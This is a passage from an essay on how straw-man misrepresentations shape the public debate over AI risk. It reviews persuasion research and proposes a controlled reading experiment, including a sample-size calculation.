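Younis chose charities partly because people are willing to change their minds about them, and warns that the results may not hold for more polarizing subjects. Opinions about AI risk are probably firmer, at least among people who already have them. For those people, Seremeta's results are the better guide, and they suggest that a misstatement will mostly please readers who already agree with the writer. Talisse and Aikin argue that straw men are especially effective with an audience that already thinks the target is weak. A joke about *The Terminator* may please such readers without changing anyone's mind.

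Straw men may work better on people who have no firm opinion. Even most of the machine learning researchers Gates interviewed had never heard of AI alignment. Readers this unfamiliar with the subject can't easily spot a distortion, and if AI risk also seems remote from their lives, they may rely on who is speaking. The reputation of LeCun or Hinton could then matter more to them than whether he has described his opponents correctly. Straw men worked best under conditions that are common in this debate, which gives us reason to expect an effect but doesn't measure one.

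The experiments also suggest that readers are most likely to miss small changes in wording, such as replacing "could" with "will". That change keeps almost all of the original words, like the change from financial costs to financial ruin, and it resembles the changes of scope that Seremeta's participants usually failed to mention. Two of the 14 recent skeptical articles made this kind of change. Anyone who knows Bostrom's or Russell's work will notice "AI will turn evil", because it is far from anything they wrote.

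Popularizers can also benefit when readers aren't paying close attention. A casual reader might become more worried about AI after reading that machines will enslave humanity. But proponents probably also lose trust when they misrepresent skeptics. A proponent who says skeptics haven't read the literature may look less trustworthy to readers who know that LeCun has debated Russell.

In Younis's experiments, speakers who described the other side's arguments accurately came across as neither more nor less trustworthy, reasonable or persuasive than speakers who didn't mention those arguments. Perhaps they gained nothing because they didn't go on to answer the arguments. Younis cites earlier research in which messages that raised opposing arguments and refuted them were more credible and persuasive than one-sided messages. So a skeptic would probably do better to state Russell's point about off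 switches correctly and then explain why engineers can deal with it.

### A direct test

To measure the effect for AI, researchers could give people an opinion article that rejects the AI risk argument. The writer would describe the argument accurately in one version and say in the other that proponents expect machines to turn evil. The rest of the article should be identical, including the main objection, which could be LeCun's claim that engineers would always keep a way to correct a machine. That objection applies to both versions, so any difference in the results would come from the description.

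Half of the readers of each version would first see a fair summary of the argument, to test whether knowing the original protects people from being misled. After reading their version, everyone would rate the four premises and the writer's trustworthiness, and explain in their own words what people who worry about AI believe. They would then read a short reply from a proponent and answer the same questions again, and once more two weeks later to see which effects had lasted.

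Such an experiment would need a lot of people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 percent level of significance, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people. For a small effect of 0.2, that is 392 per group. Finding out whether the summary changes the effect of the distortion by the same amount takes twice as many in each of the four groups, or about 3,100 people altogether. The reading experiment in Field's survey was far smaller.

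Keeping the objection constant makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out much of a straw man's appeal, which is that the distorted claim is easier to refute. Two more groups could read the same pair of descriptions, followed by the objection that machines feel no hatred. Researchers could also have a proponent misdescribe the skeptics, for instance by claiming they think AI will never improve.

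The readers' own descriptions of the argument might be the most useful result. Readers of the distorted article might be just as worried about AI as readers of the accurate one, but more likely to write that proponents expect evil machines. In that case, the straw man would have misinformed them without persuading them. An experiment that measured only agreement would not detect this.
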